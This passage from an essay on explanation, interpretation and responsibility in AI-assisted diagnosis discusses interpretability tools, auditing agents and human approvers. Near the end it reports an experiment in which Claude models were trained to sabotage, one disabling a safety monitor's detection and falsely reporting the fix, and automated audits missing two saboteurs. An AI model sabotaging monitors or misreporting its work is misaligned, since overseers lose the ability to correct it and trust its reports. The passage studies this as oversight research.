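the squared distance between the two. The descriptions eventually allowed the third model to recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the numbers.

The descriptions can still be false in their details. For example, a description produced from a text about a dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read them for themes and recurring claims, and check the conclusions by other means. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native speaker of Russian. This was an explanation of the model's behaviour, but it did not mention the underlying fault, just as the valve's attribution did not mention the boiler. The researchers found the fault by searching the training data, where someone had translated prompts into English and left the replies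 in the original language.

Agents with this tool were also better than agents with other tools at finding the cause of the 2025 model's misbehaviour, and could do so without its training data. The auditing agents' successes all involve behaviour that researchers planted, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the tools help as much with behaviour that arises by itself. An agent may also get the right answer without interpreting anything. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that language models may reproduce published findings from memory or by informed guessing, which a test that checks only the final answer will not reveal.

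### Whether to call it interpretation

For Palacio and colleagues, explanations serve understanding, which they regard as unique to humans, so they would not say that the third language model in this arrangement receives one. When a machine consumes the output, it becomes "part of a verification system". That description fits the reconstruction step, which only tests how much information the prose contains.

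It fits other uses less well. Bohne and colleagues suggest collecting the heatmaps for one error code and, once enough of them agree, training a more specialized classifier on the part of the signal the heatmaps highlight. The machine would be learning from the heatmaps, not verifying anything. It doesn't fit the auditing agents either, since they use a tool's output to form a hypothesis about something that wasn't in that output.

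Zhong's warning is more limited: running an "Interpret" module is not the same as a person's cognitive interpretation. This seems right, and it is compatible with everything the agents did, since an agent may find the hidden objective while the engineer who reads its report understands neither the evidence nor the conclusion. Zhong would also treat a rationale that nobody can trace to its evidence as an unresolved gap in the explanation, however fluent it is. This would include much of what language models write about their diagnoses.

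A functional reading keeps Sipple and Youssef's distinction but defines each side by its task. Explaining means saying what in the input or the model led to the output, and interpreting means using that explanation, with other knowledge, to work out what is wrong. Any person or machine that does the second task is the interpreter. Sokol and Flach already allow for this when they write that reasoning may be algorithmic or mental.

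The functional reading is the most useful of the three for describing diagnosis because it gives a test that applies to both a technician and a program. If a program names the right fault as often as the technician does, on faults that neither has seen before, there seems little reason to deny that it interprets. The program may have no idea what a cold office is like or why anyone would mind, but a technician can find the broken boiler without minding the cold. Such a lack of understanding would matter more for Broniatowski's kind of interpretation, in which the meaning of a result depends on the values of the person deciding. A program can state that antibiotics have side effects, but it can't decide for a patient how much they matter.

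### When a person only approves

Suppose a program reads the attribution, names the fault and recommends a repair, and the technician clicks "approve". Meske and colleagues ask how to allocate responsibility when an explanation that is easy to follow but imperfect informs a serious decision. What the technician's approval means depends on which definition is used, though none of the definitions directly settles who is responsible.

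If Palacio and colleagues are right, a technician who never looked at the attribution has not received an explanation, so the company cannot say it explained the fault to a human expert. It ran an automatic process, and whoever built and chose that process has to answer for its reliability. On Zhong's account, the technician has interpreted only what they made sense of. If that was one sentence of advice, they can answer for how they understood it, but not for evidence they never saw. Zhong's record of where each claim came from would help an investigator find the step that went wrong. On the functional reading, the program was the interpreter and the technician was a checker, so the company has to test the program as it would test a new technician, and test the checking separately.

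Responsibility should stay with the people who decided to rely on the program because, unlike the program, they can pay for the damage or lose their licence. The technician's share should depend on whether they could realistically have caught the mistake, which requires time, access to the evidence and the authority to refuse. Without these, their approval mostly just puts a person's name on the decision. The European AI Act's rules on human oversight seem to have been written with this danger in mind.

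An experiment at Anthropic shows how much depends on what the approver reads. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of a Claude model and trained three of them to sabotage the company's work. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory, one of the saboteurs disabled the monitor's detection functions and reported that the problem was fixed. An automated agent tested all five versions in many conversations and wrote a report on each. The reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

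A researcher with two hours and access to the conversations classified all five versions correctly. The agent had noticed the sabotage in almost every individual conversation where it occurred, but lost that evidence when combining thousands of conversations into an overall report. Someone who only approved the reports would have passed two saboteurs. The test involved one researcher and five models, and the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues also note that the agent would have succeeded alone if they had compared the saboteurs with the ordinary released model, which misbehaves less than the two harmless versions.

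The same method would also work for technicians and physicians. A company could occasionally add a diagnosis it knows is wrong to the queue, stop the repair before it does any harm, and record how often the approver objects. If approvers almost never object, the company is relying on the program alone and should judge the arrangement by the program's error rate.
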